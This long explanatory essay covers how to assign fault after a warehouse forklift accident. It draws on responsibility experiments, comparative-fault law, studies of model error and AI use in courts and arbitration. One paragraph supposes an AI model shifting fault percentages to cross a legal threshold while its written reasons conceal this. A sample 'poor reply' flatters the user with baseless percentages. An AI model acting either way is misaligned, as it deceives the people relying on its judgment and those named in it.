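Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested whether people treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that each person's share shrinks as more people fail. They used a team game in which each player had to click on a moving dot often enough within a time limit. In one version, the team won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. Participants blamed A more when only C succeeded than when only B did. Three players failed in both cases, so splitting a fixed quantity among them would have given A the same blame. The formula predicts the difference, because B's success made A's failure matter less.

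Lagnado and colleagues (2013) found a case where the formula fails. Their 40 participants judged how critical a player was to the team's chances beforehand and how responsible the player was for the result. In one team of four, a single success would have been enough to win, and everyone failed. Each player's failure was decisive, so the formula gives each a score of 1. In another team, all four had to succeed and everyone failed, so the formula gives each only 1/4. Yet participants held the player more responsible in the second team, probably because that team had depended on every member from the start. When the structure of the task stayed the same, participants did assign more responsibility to a player whose result was decisive, so both how critical and how decisive a player is seem to matter. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) also links judgments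 of how critical someone is to judgments of responsibility.

Preventing the warehouse accident was a similar team task. In version A, any one person acting properly would have prevented it. In version B, once Priya had left the path, Lee and Dana both had to do their jobs to prevent it. The formula halves their scores from version A to version B, but the experiment suggests that people might hold them more responsible in version B. This is only an extrapolation, because the experiment used a game in which nobody had a legal duty, an excuse or a supervisor.

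People also blame someone more for a larger error. In an earlier game that Lagnado and colleagues describe, players estimated the number of triangles in a picture, and the team lost if anyone was off by more than two. Participants put more blame on a player who was off by four than on one who was off by three, though the team lost either way. They would probably blame Dana more for driving at 6 metres per second than at 4, even if Dana could not have stopped in time at either speed.

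Several people can be fully responsible for the same outcome. Lagnado and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that "fully" responsible does not mean "solely" responsible. They also note that courts do not give a murderer a shorter sentence for having had accomplices. Damages, however, have to be divided because the victim's loss is a fixed sum.

### Turning fault into money

Suppose Priya's losses come to $100,000. Under comparative fault, the court reduces her award by her own percentage of fault, so if she is 20% at fault, she recovers $80,000. If her share is larger, some US states keep reducing the award in proportion (pure comparative fault), while others award nothing once her share reaches a threshold (modified comparative fault). A few places keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which she recovers nothing if she is at fault at all.

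| Priya's share of fault | Pure rule | Modified, 51% bar | Modified, 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 51% | $49,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, counted 12 states with a pure rule, 21 with a 51% bar and 11 with a 50% bar. That count is old, so a model should check the current rule where the accident happened. In a state with a 51% bar, a model that raised its estimate of Priya's fault from 49% to 51% would reduce her award from $51,000 to nothing, and even a change from 50% to 51% would cost her $50,000.

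How the court divides the remaining fault among the workers may matter much less to Priya. Employers are usually vicariously liable for what their workers do on the job, which means they answer for the workers' fault even if they weren't at fault themselves. Suppose the court assigns 20% of the fault to Priya, 40% to Dana, 25% to Lee and 15% to Omar. The warehouse company would owe Priya $80,000 however the court split the 80% among its three workers.

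Suppose that Lee worked for an outside repair firm that has gone bankrupt. Priya could still collect the full $80,000 from the warehouse company under joint and several liability, but only Dana's and Omar's shares, a total of $55,000, under proportionate liability. Some states switch between these rules when a defendant's share of the fault reaches a threshold. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

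### What juries do near a threshold

Jurors who know about a threshold may adjust their fault percentages to avoid it. Best and Donohue compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, all from states with either a pure rule or a 51% bar. Most of the juries under the 51% bar probably knew its effect.

| Plaintiff's share of fault | Juries under a pure rule | Juries under a 51% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
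| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Some of the gap in the bottom row must come from people who never sued because they expected to recover nothing. Their absence raises the percentages in all the other rows, so it can explain part of the surplus at 50% and just below, although Best and Donohue argue that it can't. If it were the only cause, about 14% of the findings under a 51% bar would fall between 40% and 49%, and about 19% would be exactly 50%. The surplus at 40–49% is therefore the better evidence that juries shade their findings. Even under a pure rule, where 50% has no special legal effect, 16% of juries chose exactly that figure, so many of these percentages are probably round numbers rather than precise measurements.

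Nguyen and colleagues tested the same suspicion on 199 US participants acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories in which a generative AI system had helped cause harm, such as a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping. They first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself, then divided it again without the AI, which the law does not treat as a person. Some then learned about a rule with a threshold, and others only about rules without one. After a calculator showed them what their percentages would mean in dollars, they divided the fault a third time.

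Crossing a threshold was rare, occurring in 10 of 258 records among those who had learned about one and 3 of 131 in the control group. Pooling all four rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that learning about a threshold made a finding on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the rules had a significant effect on its own.

This doesn't refute the evidence from real juries. The participants had already committed to percentages, many of which were far from the threshold, and no injured person was sitting in front of them. Those who did cross the threshold rarely gave the money as their reason. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to trigger joint liability, after assuming that the company had led the user to think the data would be safe, though the story contained no such promise. Another cut the victim's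 share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation. A model with information about the threshold could also adjust its percentages to cross it, and its written reasons might not reveal this.

The experiment also found that the list of candidates affects everyone's share, which matters for anyone who asks a model for percentages. Participants assigned some fault to the AI in 97 records. When they had to reassign it, the victim, the user or both took on some of it in 71 of those records. In 26, the increase was more than proportional rescaling would have produced. Dana's first message, which left out Omar, would similarly shift his share to somebody else.

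People are also more consistent about who is more at fault than about how much fault each party bears. Participants answered yes-or-no questions, based on the path model of blame, about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to. When those answers ranked one party above another, participants gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when the answers for two parties were identical, their shares came within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. "Dana was more at fault than Lee" is therefore a safer statement than "Dana was 45% at fault and Lee 30%".

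### How far off models are

The best available figures on model error come from traffic accidents. *TrafficRAG* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes a video of an accident in words, retrieves Chinese traffic regulations and similar past cases, and has a language model write a liability report. The system's liability percentages differed from those in the reference reports by 5.5 points on average, compared with 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

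The system's average error was 31.8 points without any retrieved material, 23.6 with only the regulations, and 15.7 with only the past cases. The cases probably help more because traffic law sets out who must give way but rarely how to split the loss. Using both reduced the error to 10.4, and selecting regulations and cases that supported each other reduced it to 5.5.

*Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tamura and Shin, 2026) tested GPT-5 on dashcam footage. When GPT-5 had video frames and written notes on the accident, its estimate of the driver's share of responsibility was off by 12.1 points on average, and it identified the party mainly responsible 89% of the time. When it had only a description of the scene, which is closer to what a chatbot gets from Dana, its estimate was off by 24.9 points and it identified the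 main party 63% of the time. The missing frames may not explain the whole difference, because the notes that came with them also covered the accident's causes.

A small model that Tamura and Shin trained for the task had a much lower error with the frames, 4.9 points. But another language model wrote the reference percentages, and the small model was trained on percentages from the same source, so its score mostly shows that it learned to imitate that source. Tamura and Shin warn against treating the labels as legal truth.

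*AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) used human annotators and asked for a coarser judgment of whether one party was mainly responsible, two parties shared responsibility equally, or there had been no accident. Its specially trained model chose correctly for 72% of the accident videos, while four small general models did so for between 6% and 34%. The general models failed largely because they tended to answer "no accident", so their low scores are little evidence of how they judge fault. The trained model more often reported accidents that hadn't happened. It was right about 81% of the videos without an accident, compared with at least 97% for the general models.

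Under a pure rule, an error of 7 points would change Priya's award by about $7,000. Under a 51% bar, the same error could turn a share that a court would have put at 46% into an estimate of 53%, wrongly suggesting that she had no claim. Newer models will probably read the footage better, and GPT-5 is already well behind the leading ones, but better models can't remove people's disagreement about the right percentage.

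These tests also simplify the question by including only the parties on the road. Cases involving a delivery driver leave out the company that set the delivery schedule.

### When the workplace is part of the cause

In a warehouse, that omission could be serious. The site may have had no rule for taking forklifts out of service when checks were overdue, targets that rewarded speed, or a walkway that crossed a driving lane. Even so, the person closest to the harm is the easiest to blame. Nguyen and colleagues mention Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator bears too much of the responsibility for a system's failure.

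Safety investigators use root-cause analysis to look beyond the operator, asking why until they reach something the organisation can change. The forklift failed to stop because its brakes were worn. The brakes were worn because Lee skipped the check, perhaps because a manager had sent him to another job and nobody covered for him. That happened because the site let forklifts run with overdue checks. Each answer is a causal claim that needs as much evidence as any other, and investigators partly choose where to stop asking. An investigator who started from Dana's speed would end up at Omar's instruction and the targets that led to it.

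Some organisations go further and hold blame-free reviews, promising not to use what people say to punish them. The main argument is that the review needs information only the workers have. Lee knows why he skipped the check and Dana knows what Omar said, but both have reason to keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs. Dismissing Dana would also leave the targets and the brake checks unchanged.

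The argument against calling the harm a "process failure" is that some conduct deserves a penalty whatever the state of the system. If Dana had been drinking, colleagues would reasonably object to a review that discussed only brake schedules. Priya may want a person to answer for her injury, and a finding of "process failure" doesn't identify one. It can also protect the managers who set the targets and decided not to pay for cover in the workshop.

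The just culture approach is meant to keep the benefits of open reporting without excusing everything. It separates honest mistakes, which call for support and better procedures, from risky habits, which call for coaching, and from reckless conduct, which may justify discipline. A common test is whether another competent worker with the same training and under the same pressure would have done the same thing. If most drivers speed whenever Omar is behind schedule, punishing Dana alone would be arbitrary and probably useless, but if only Dana speeds, the problem is more likely to be her. Lee might need only better cover if his manager called him away, but he would deserve discipline if he had signed for a check he never did.

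Just culture still depends on someone judging which category applies, and a manager who wants to protect the targets has a reason to call the speeding reckless. It is therefore a better guide when the person choosing the category did not set the conditions under review.

A fault in the system doesn't automatically reduce anyone's individual fault, unless shares of blame are required to add up to 100%. Dana may be fully responsible for choosing to speed, and the company fully responsible for rewarding it. A fault in the system belongs in the explanation of the accident only if it contributed to the accident. Lagnado and colleagues describe an inquest into a London siege in which three police marksmen shot a man dead. The jury criticised the police command structure and the failure to consider letting the man's wife speak to him, but decided that none of these shortcomings had contributed to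 his death. Similarly, if Lee's manager would have sent the forklift out even with a rule about overdue checks, the lack of a rule did not cause Priya's injury, though the company should still write one.

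## Writing the answer

By this stage the model has worked out what Dana's account leaves open, which acts may have made a difference and what each person might deserve criticism for. Most of that reasoning won't fit into a reply that anyone would want to read. Six rules cover what should stay in:

1. Say whose account the answer relies on.
2. Keep cause, responsibility, blame and liability apart, with a separate statement for each one the user needs.
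3. Name the standard behind any criticism, such as the site speed limit, and the country or state behind any statement about the law.
4. If a disputed or unknown fact would change the verdict, give the verdict both ways.
5. Say what evidence would settle that fact.
6. Give a percentage only with its meaning and a range.

An answer can leave out legal details the user doesn't need, such as the jurisdiction in a quarrel about the washing-up, or damages when the user only wants to know whether to apologise.

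### Two replies to Dana

Suppose Dana has sent the longer message about the courier who "wandered out" and has since added that Omar said to hurry. Here is a poor reply:

> This wasn't your fault. The courier left the walkway without looking, and the main cause was that Lee didn't check the brakes. Omar was also pressuring you. I'd say Lee was 50% responsible, the courier 30% and you 20%, so you won't be liable. Every accident has many sides, so I hope you'll be kind to yourself.

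And here is a sound one:

> That sounds frightening. Going only on what you've told me, you were partly at fault, because you chose to drive over the site limit and a faster forklift takes longer to stop. Omar telling you to hurry makes that less serious, especially if drivers who refused got into trouble, and he may share the blame. Your speed probably contributed. The brakes may have too, but a heavy load or a wet floor can also lengthen a stop, so I can't say that Lee missed a check. A brake test would help, and so would knowing how far ahead the courier stepped out. Even if you'd have hit the courier at the limit, speeding was still careless. I don't know why the courier was off the path or whether anyone had explained the route. Who has to pay is a separate legal question. Which country or state did this happen in?

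The worst fault in the poor reply is that it never mentions Dana's speed. Dana admitted going fast, and speed was the part of the accident that Dana controlled.

The poor reply also presents Dana's guess about Lee as a finding. If Dana repeated it to a manager and the log then showed a completed check, Lee would have a fair complaint and Dana would look unreliable. The sound reply gives the other explanations and names the test that would help choose between them.

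"So you won't be liable" doesn't follow from anything before it. A person with a 20% share of fault may well owe something, and Dana's employer may have to pay Priya regardless of how much blame Dana deserves. A sound reply leaves the question of liability open until Dana says where the accident happened.

The three percentages add up to 100 without including Omar, whom the reply also criticises. The reply doesn't explain what they measure, and they are far too exact. GPT-5 was off by an average of 25 points when it had only a description of a traffic accident, and an error that size would turn 20% into 45%. If Dana needs a number for an insurer, a better answer would be "If a court divided the damages among the four of you, your share might be anywhere from 25% to 70%, and that's a rough guess." A range that wide is often a good reason to leave the number out.

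Both replies are kind to Dana, but the poor one does it by clearing Dana of fault.

The sound reply takes more than twice as many words. Dana may stop reading after the first paragraph, so the main judgment comes first and the conditions later. Each doubt is also about a particular fact. "I've only heard your side, so I can't judge" would be shorter, but it applies to every dispute and gives Dana nothing to check.

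### Giving a verdict or only the considerations

Some people would rather the model gave no verdict, because it has heard only one side and because people who ask a chatbot to judge their quarrels may get less practice at judging for themselves. A list of considerations avoids these problems, but it lets the user choose which ones to count, and Dana would probably start with the courier. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a model that gives no verdict may still seem to approve of what the user did.

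A reasonable compromise is to give only the parts of the verdict that no plausible missing fact would overturn. Dana was careless to speed in order to finish sooner, whatever Priya or Lee might say. The claim that Dana was more at fault than Lee is much less certain, because Lee might have signed for a check he never did, or might never have known it was due. The model should leave out that comparison and explain which missing fact it depends on.

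It should also consider whether anyone was at fault, since "Whose fault was it?" assumes that somebody was. Nobody is at fault, for example, when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from between parked cars. Du and Chen had language models judge simulated accidents with no culprit. The models named someone in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Most of this work used Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, and current models may do better. Still, a developer could tell the model to consider whether nobody was at fault before it compares people.

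### When one party is clearly at fault

Looking for the other side of the story can sometimes do harm. Suppose a user writes that her partner hit her because she came home late, and asks whether she provoked him. Her lateness might pass the but-for test, since he might not have hit her that evening otherwise. But she bears none of the blame, because being late neither justifies nor excuses hitting someone. A reply that recommends better communication on both sides would treat a cause as a fault. It would probably also echo what he tells her, and it might persuade her to stay somewhere dangerous.

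Here too, the model has only one account, and people who abuse their partners sometimes present themselves as the victim. The model should therefore be careful with labels and with predictions about a man it has never heard from. "Your partner is an abuser" is a lot to conclude from one paragraph. But the model should still judge the conduct she describes. "From what you've told me, he is responsible for hitting you, and your coming home late doesn't change that" is firm and makes clear that the judgment rests on her account. The model's first question should then be whether she is safe now, rather than what he would say.

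The same rule has to apply when he is the user. If he writes that she makes him so angry that he hits her, and asks whether it is partly her fault, the AI should give him the same verdict.

Cases where both partners have used violence are harder. Who struck first on one evening may matter less than whether one partner has controlled and frightened the other for years, and a single message may not show this history. The model can then state that it is unclear how to divide the blame, while still treating the danger as urgent.

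### People who blame themselves

Now suppose Lee is the user and writes: "I skipped the check and now a woman can't walk. This is all on me." Comfort may be all Lee can take in that evening. But if he skipped the check to leave early, "It wasn't your fault" is false. He may see that it's false and distrust the rest of the reply. If he believes it, he loses a reason to apologise or to tell the site what he knows about the brakes.

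An accurate answer will often also be the more comforting one. When Lee says the accident was "all on me," he leaves out Dana's speed and Omar's instruction, and he may be judging himself by what he learned only afterward. Simply agreeing with him would be sycophantic too. If he left for an urgent safety repair and reported the missed check, the model can honestly tell him that he deserves little or no blame. If he left early, it can tell him that he was wrong to skip the check but isn't to blame for how fast Dana drove.

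Lee's need for comfort is better treated as a reason to delay the judgment about blame. If Lee seems likely to harm himself, the model should deal with that first and leave the question of blame until later. Postponing a judgment is not lying, but it becomes evasive if Lee asks directly and the model pretends to have no view.

### Naming people as wrongdoers

Dana's messages name Lee and Omar, so the model has to discuss them to be useful. The risk of harming them with a false claim grows when other people are likely to read what the model writes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes false and damaging information about a person among its examples of model errors, and notes that social media may amplify it. If Dana asks for a post to the staff group about the accident, the model should describe what Dana saw, that the forklift barely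 slowed, and leave out the claim that Lee never checked the brakes.

Too much caution also does harm, because it tends to favour people with the means to complain. A model that freely criticises "the mechanic" but turns vague about a chief executive applies two standards. Where a court or an official inquiry has found someone at fault, the model should name the person and the body that made the finding, and mention any appeal. Where there are only allegations, it can report who made them and how the accused person answered. Describing conduct is also safer than describing character, since a log could prove or disprove that Lee "skipped the check", while calling Lee "a careless mechanic" invites an argument about Lee's whole career.

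### What the laboratories' own guidance asks for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Dana could therefore ask for the best case in Dana's defence and get it, but writing "wandered" instead of "walked" would not count as a request for that case.

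OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an earlier revision in August that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Lee obviously never checked those brakes" is one such premise.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to whether the model should give a verdict. The passage's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. This suggests that the model can say an apology to Priya seems due and let Dana decide whether to make one. The passage doesn't seem to require the model to withhold its verdict, since a frank assessment is part of what Dana needs in order to choose.

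Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on character and less on rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. Its strict standard of honesty rules out white lies and false impressions created by selective framing, so the poor reply to Dana would fail even if every sentence in it were true. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes part of the reasoning, which appeals to the place of honesty in human ethics and to Claude's influence on society. A friend who tells Lee a kind lie affects one person, while a model that told such lies would repeat them to everyone in Lee's position. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, lists balancing honesty with compassion, and with the protection of sensitive information, among the difficult trade-offs.

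The constitution also criticises moralizing when nobody has asked for it. Dana did ask, so telling Dana that the speeding was wrong answers the question. A closing paragraph on the importance of pedestrian safety would be moralizing.

The two companies' guidance on legal advice differs more in emphasis. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec had a rule that models should provide information without giving regulated advice. This was a developer-level rule, which a business building its own product on the model could override. Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on frank advice that fits the person's situation. Explaining to Priya that some states bar a claim once her share of fault reaches 51% is information, while telling her not to sue is advice. But the 51% rule is of little use to her until somebody applies it to her facts,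 so a model that gives only general information may leave out what she most needs. The six rules allow a model to apply it, provided that the model names the state and makes the result conditional on the facts.

Published guidance describes what a company aims for, and its models may fall short. In OpenAI's own tests of text conversations, the later GPT-5 models complied with the Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests cover every part of the Spec that applies to text, so the rate for disputes over fault could be higher or lower.

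### Letting a program test the causes

Such guidance still leaves the causal logic to the language model. A developer can instead split the work, as with the warehouse equations, so that the model extracts the facts, an ordinary program applies the causal test, and the model puts the result into words. HCR-Reasoner, which uses a form and fixed rules, is a simple version of this. Dana could correct such a form directly, for example by changing the entry for "Lee skipped the check" from "yes" to "unknown".

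Audita, the auditing system by Du and Chen, is a more elaborate example. It takes its facts from signed records instead of having a model extract them from a story, and it works in five steps:

1. Every agent signs each message it sends, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. A record that nobody can secretly alter stores the messages.
2. After something goes wrong, the program discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as an order to a machine that was locked.
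3. It searches the remaining acts and omissions for the smallest sets that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, holding other facts fixed where necessary.
4. It runs the incident again with those acts changed, and reports them as a cause only if the risk of harm falls.
5. It checks separately whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

Each cause then gets a score:

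degree of responsibility = 1 / (number of acts in the cause + number of facts held fixed)

In version B, the skipped check and the speed are two acts that together form one cause, with nothing held fixed. Lee and Dana therefore each score 1/2, as they do under Chockler and Halpern's formula.

When evidence is missing, Audita reports a range of scores that covers every possibility the surviving records allow. The same method works for Dana. Suppose we know only that Priya stepped out between 5 and 10 metres ahead. With the stopping distances worked out earlier, Dana's degree of responsibility is between 1/2 and 1. Lee's is between 0 and 1, because sound brakes would not have helped at 7 metres. Lee's range is wider, so measuring the distance matters more to Lee than to Dana.

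Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. In each team, three models solved the problem and a fourth, the aggregator, combined their answers. They measured error as the distance between the reported responsibility scores and the correct ones. The error averaged 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need to know the right answer to the problem. Without the check for broken duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408. In at least 95% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a judge that named a single culprit nearly always left someone out.

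The second test used over 1,000 simulated incidents, with structures drawn from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on any of the five main types, while the best judges averaged 0.303. But the correct answers rest on much the same definitions of causation and duty that Audita applies. Its perfect score is therefore good evidence that it computes those definitions properly, but little evidence that they are the right ones.

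In one set of incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had given the required order to halt. Language model judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the person who had a duty to give that order as a candidate. Dana's first message creates the same risk because it left out Omar. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. This is a strong reason for a reply to name the standard it uses to assign blame.

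In another test of Audita, malicious agents rigged 600 incidents so that an innocent agent's ordinary conduct became a real cause of the harm. Audita identified the innocent agent as a cause every time but never as culpable, because the agent had broken no duty. A model that inferred blame directly from causation would have blamed it.

All of this depends on a correct causal model and a complete record. Du and Chen built pairs of incidents with identical written records that differed only in whether a second command had physically taken effect. Any method that reads only the text must give both incidents the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. When they moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not shift it onto anyone else. A reduced version identified the responsible agent in 41% of 184 written logs that could not be rerun, no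 better than the language model judges, which scored 41 to 51%. The tests used software and simulations, with no physical robots, and Du and Chen intend the results as an input to human and legal judgment.

Dana's conversation is much more like those written logs. Nobody signed Omar's instruction, and nobody can rerun the accident. A split design would still apply the causal test consistently, but it couldn't detect a wrong equation. The model should therefore show Dana the few facts the result depends on, let her answer "I don't know", and rerun the test for each remaining possibility.

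## Using the answer in courts and workplaces

Dana can ignore a chatbot's answer, but if the warehouse manager pastes Dana's statement into the same chatbot and asks whom to discipline, Lee may lose his job over an answer he has never seen. Judges, arbitrators and investigators have similar power over the parties, so they have to meet standards that someone advising Dana does not.

### What a decision-maker must be able to show

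Lawyers use the term "procedural fairness" for the standards that govern how a decision is made. The details vary, but the main requirements are that the decision-maker can identify the evidence, give reasons, show that the other side had a chance to reply, and name a person who is accountable for the decision.

A model can list the documents it used and draft reasons for its verdict, although those reasons may not be what produced it. It cannot give Lee a hearing. If the manager's only evidence is Dana's remark that Lee "never checked those brakes", someone has to ask Lee to respond to it and check the service log. A model also cannot lose its job or face cross-examination for getting Lee's case wrong.

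| Who uses the answer | What they must be able to show |
|---|---|
| Judge | Findings based on evidence both sides could challenge, and reasons the judge worked out personally |
| Arbitrator | The same, and that the award is the work of the person the parties chose |
| Expert witness | The documents, tests and method behind the opinion, in enough detail for the other side to question them |
| Personnel investigator | Whom they interviewed, what the accused worker said in reply, and why they believed one account over another |
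| Manager | The findings behind the decision, why the penalty fits them, and how the worker can appeal |

The law enforces the last two rows unevenly. Under the official Acas code in Great Britain, employers should investigate, hear the worker's case and allow an appeal. Most private employers in the US can dismiss someone without giving a reason, unless a contract or a specific statute prevents it.

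### An expert who asked for the conclusion first

In January 2020, leaking gas exploded at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killing three people and destroying roughly 200 homes. Residents sued the factory and 3M, alleging among other things that 3M had not properly serviced the gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth to write an independent report.

According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), the expert witness received $90,000 for 30 pages. A lawyer for the residents noticed a five-page document that looked AI-generated. The lawyers paused his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. In one prompt, he asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* reports that he also told ChatGPT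 in that prompt to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported the residents' claim that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report.

The conclusion may have been right. In a separate trial over the same explosion, a jury found that the factory's negligence alone was to blame (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). But the prompt had already set 3M's share at zero, so the report's agreement with that figure was no evidence for it. It would be more defensible for an expert to ask the model what each company did and which facts would raise or lower its share, then check the answer against the equipment records.

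The logs mattered because they let the other side see how the opinion came about. A US federal judge has since gone further, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). An expert's team had used prompts to choose which documents she reviewed, and the judge held that those prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, which federal Rule 26 requires experts to disclose. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. An expert who uses AI should therefore save the prompts, the files supplied and the answers from the start.

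AI-invented sources can end a case. In August 2026, a federal judge in Washington state threw out an Army nurse's claim that a supplement contained amphetamines. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a key expert had destroyed his credibility by submitting false, AI-generated citations.

### Arbitrators who lean on AI

Arbitration is a private way to resolve a dispute. The parties agree to accept the decision, called an award, of an arbitrator they choose themselves or through a method they agree on. Courts can usually overturn an award only on narrow grounds, so an arbitrator's mistake is harder to correct than a trial judge's.

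The clearest ruling so far is *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, in which the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award on 22 April 2026 because the authorities central to his reasoning did not exist. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim by a care provider and its association for about C$1.2 million in retroactive payments from the public health authority, finding that it was filed too late. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court treated his reliance on those authorities as an improper delegation of his power to decide, and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

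BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) summarises the court's position as allowing arbitrators to use AI for assistance, including drafting, but not to delegate to it. A wrong citation on a side issue won't necessarily void the award, because the error has to be serious enough to damage the integrity of the process.

This test works well when the AI leaves false citations behind. It is much harder to apply when an arbitrator accepts the AI's view of who was at fault and then finds real cases to support it. The award could look sound even though the parties received the AI's judgment instead of the arbitrator's.

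*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how hard it can be to prove that an arbitrator used AI. The losing party alleged that his arbitrator had used ChatGPT, pointing to untrue facts in the award that appeared nowhere in the record. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) notes that he also relied on weaker evidence, ChatGPT's own assessment that the award was likely AI-generated.

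A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, partly because the sum in dispute was below $75,000. It did not decide whether the allegation was true. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award under US federal law, since courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. A court in Montreal might therefore void an award that a court in San Diego would let stand on the same facts.

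The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has built AI into the process openly. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that its "AI arbitrator" was available for construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. The AAA trained the system on its past construction awards and refined it with examples labeled by experts. A case goes through these steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their documents.
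2. The AI summarises each side's case.
3. The parties check the summaries and correct them.
4. The AI drafts a recommended award.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

The third step addresses the problem of the one-sided account. If Priya's claim went through such a system, she could object to a summary that described her as "wandering" into the driving lane. Restricting the system to documents avoids asking a model which witness to believe, but it makes the system a poor fit for the warehouse case, where much depends on what Omar said and how he said it.

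It is unclear how well the system works in practice. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, in part because both sides must consent. The AAA has predicted time savings starting at 20 to 25% and cost savings of 35 to 45%. It has also said that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50%.

The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's submission. The prediction isn't binding, but it has the same weakness as Dana's chatbot. Someone who leaves out the worst fact in their case will get an encouraging forecast and may turn down a fair settlement because of it.

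The AI arbitrator may be difficult to use in California. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed SB 574, which bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* argued before the bill passed that it would make the AI arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. The AAA could reply that its human arbitrator makes the decision, but the success of that argument may depend on whether a court regards drafting the recommended award as part of deciding. Horton thinks that a categorical state ban could conflict with federal arbitration law.

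### Judges, lawyers and the right to give legal advice

The Quebec court held that decision-makers who use AI have stricter duties than lawyers do, because a judgment gets its legitimacy from the judge's own reasoning. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges from delegating decisions to another person or an AI.

California has firmer AI disclosure rules for lawyers than for judges. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. It also requires them to take reasonable steps to verify AI output, personally check every citation they file and tell the court when they used AI for a document. An earlier version of the bill would also have made judges disclose whether they had relied on AI in reaching a ruling. The final version dropped that duty and requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing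 standard for judges. This is a strange result for the parties, who can challenge an opposing lawyer's mistakes but may never learn that a judge used AI.

US states also restrict who may practise law. Their definitions differ, but publishing general legal information is usually allowed, while applying the law to another person's facts usually requires a licence. Explaining a state's 51% bar to Priya counts as general information, but telling her that her own share of the fault is about 30% and that she should sue is much closer to practising law.

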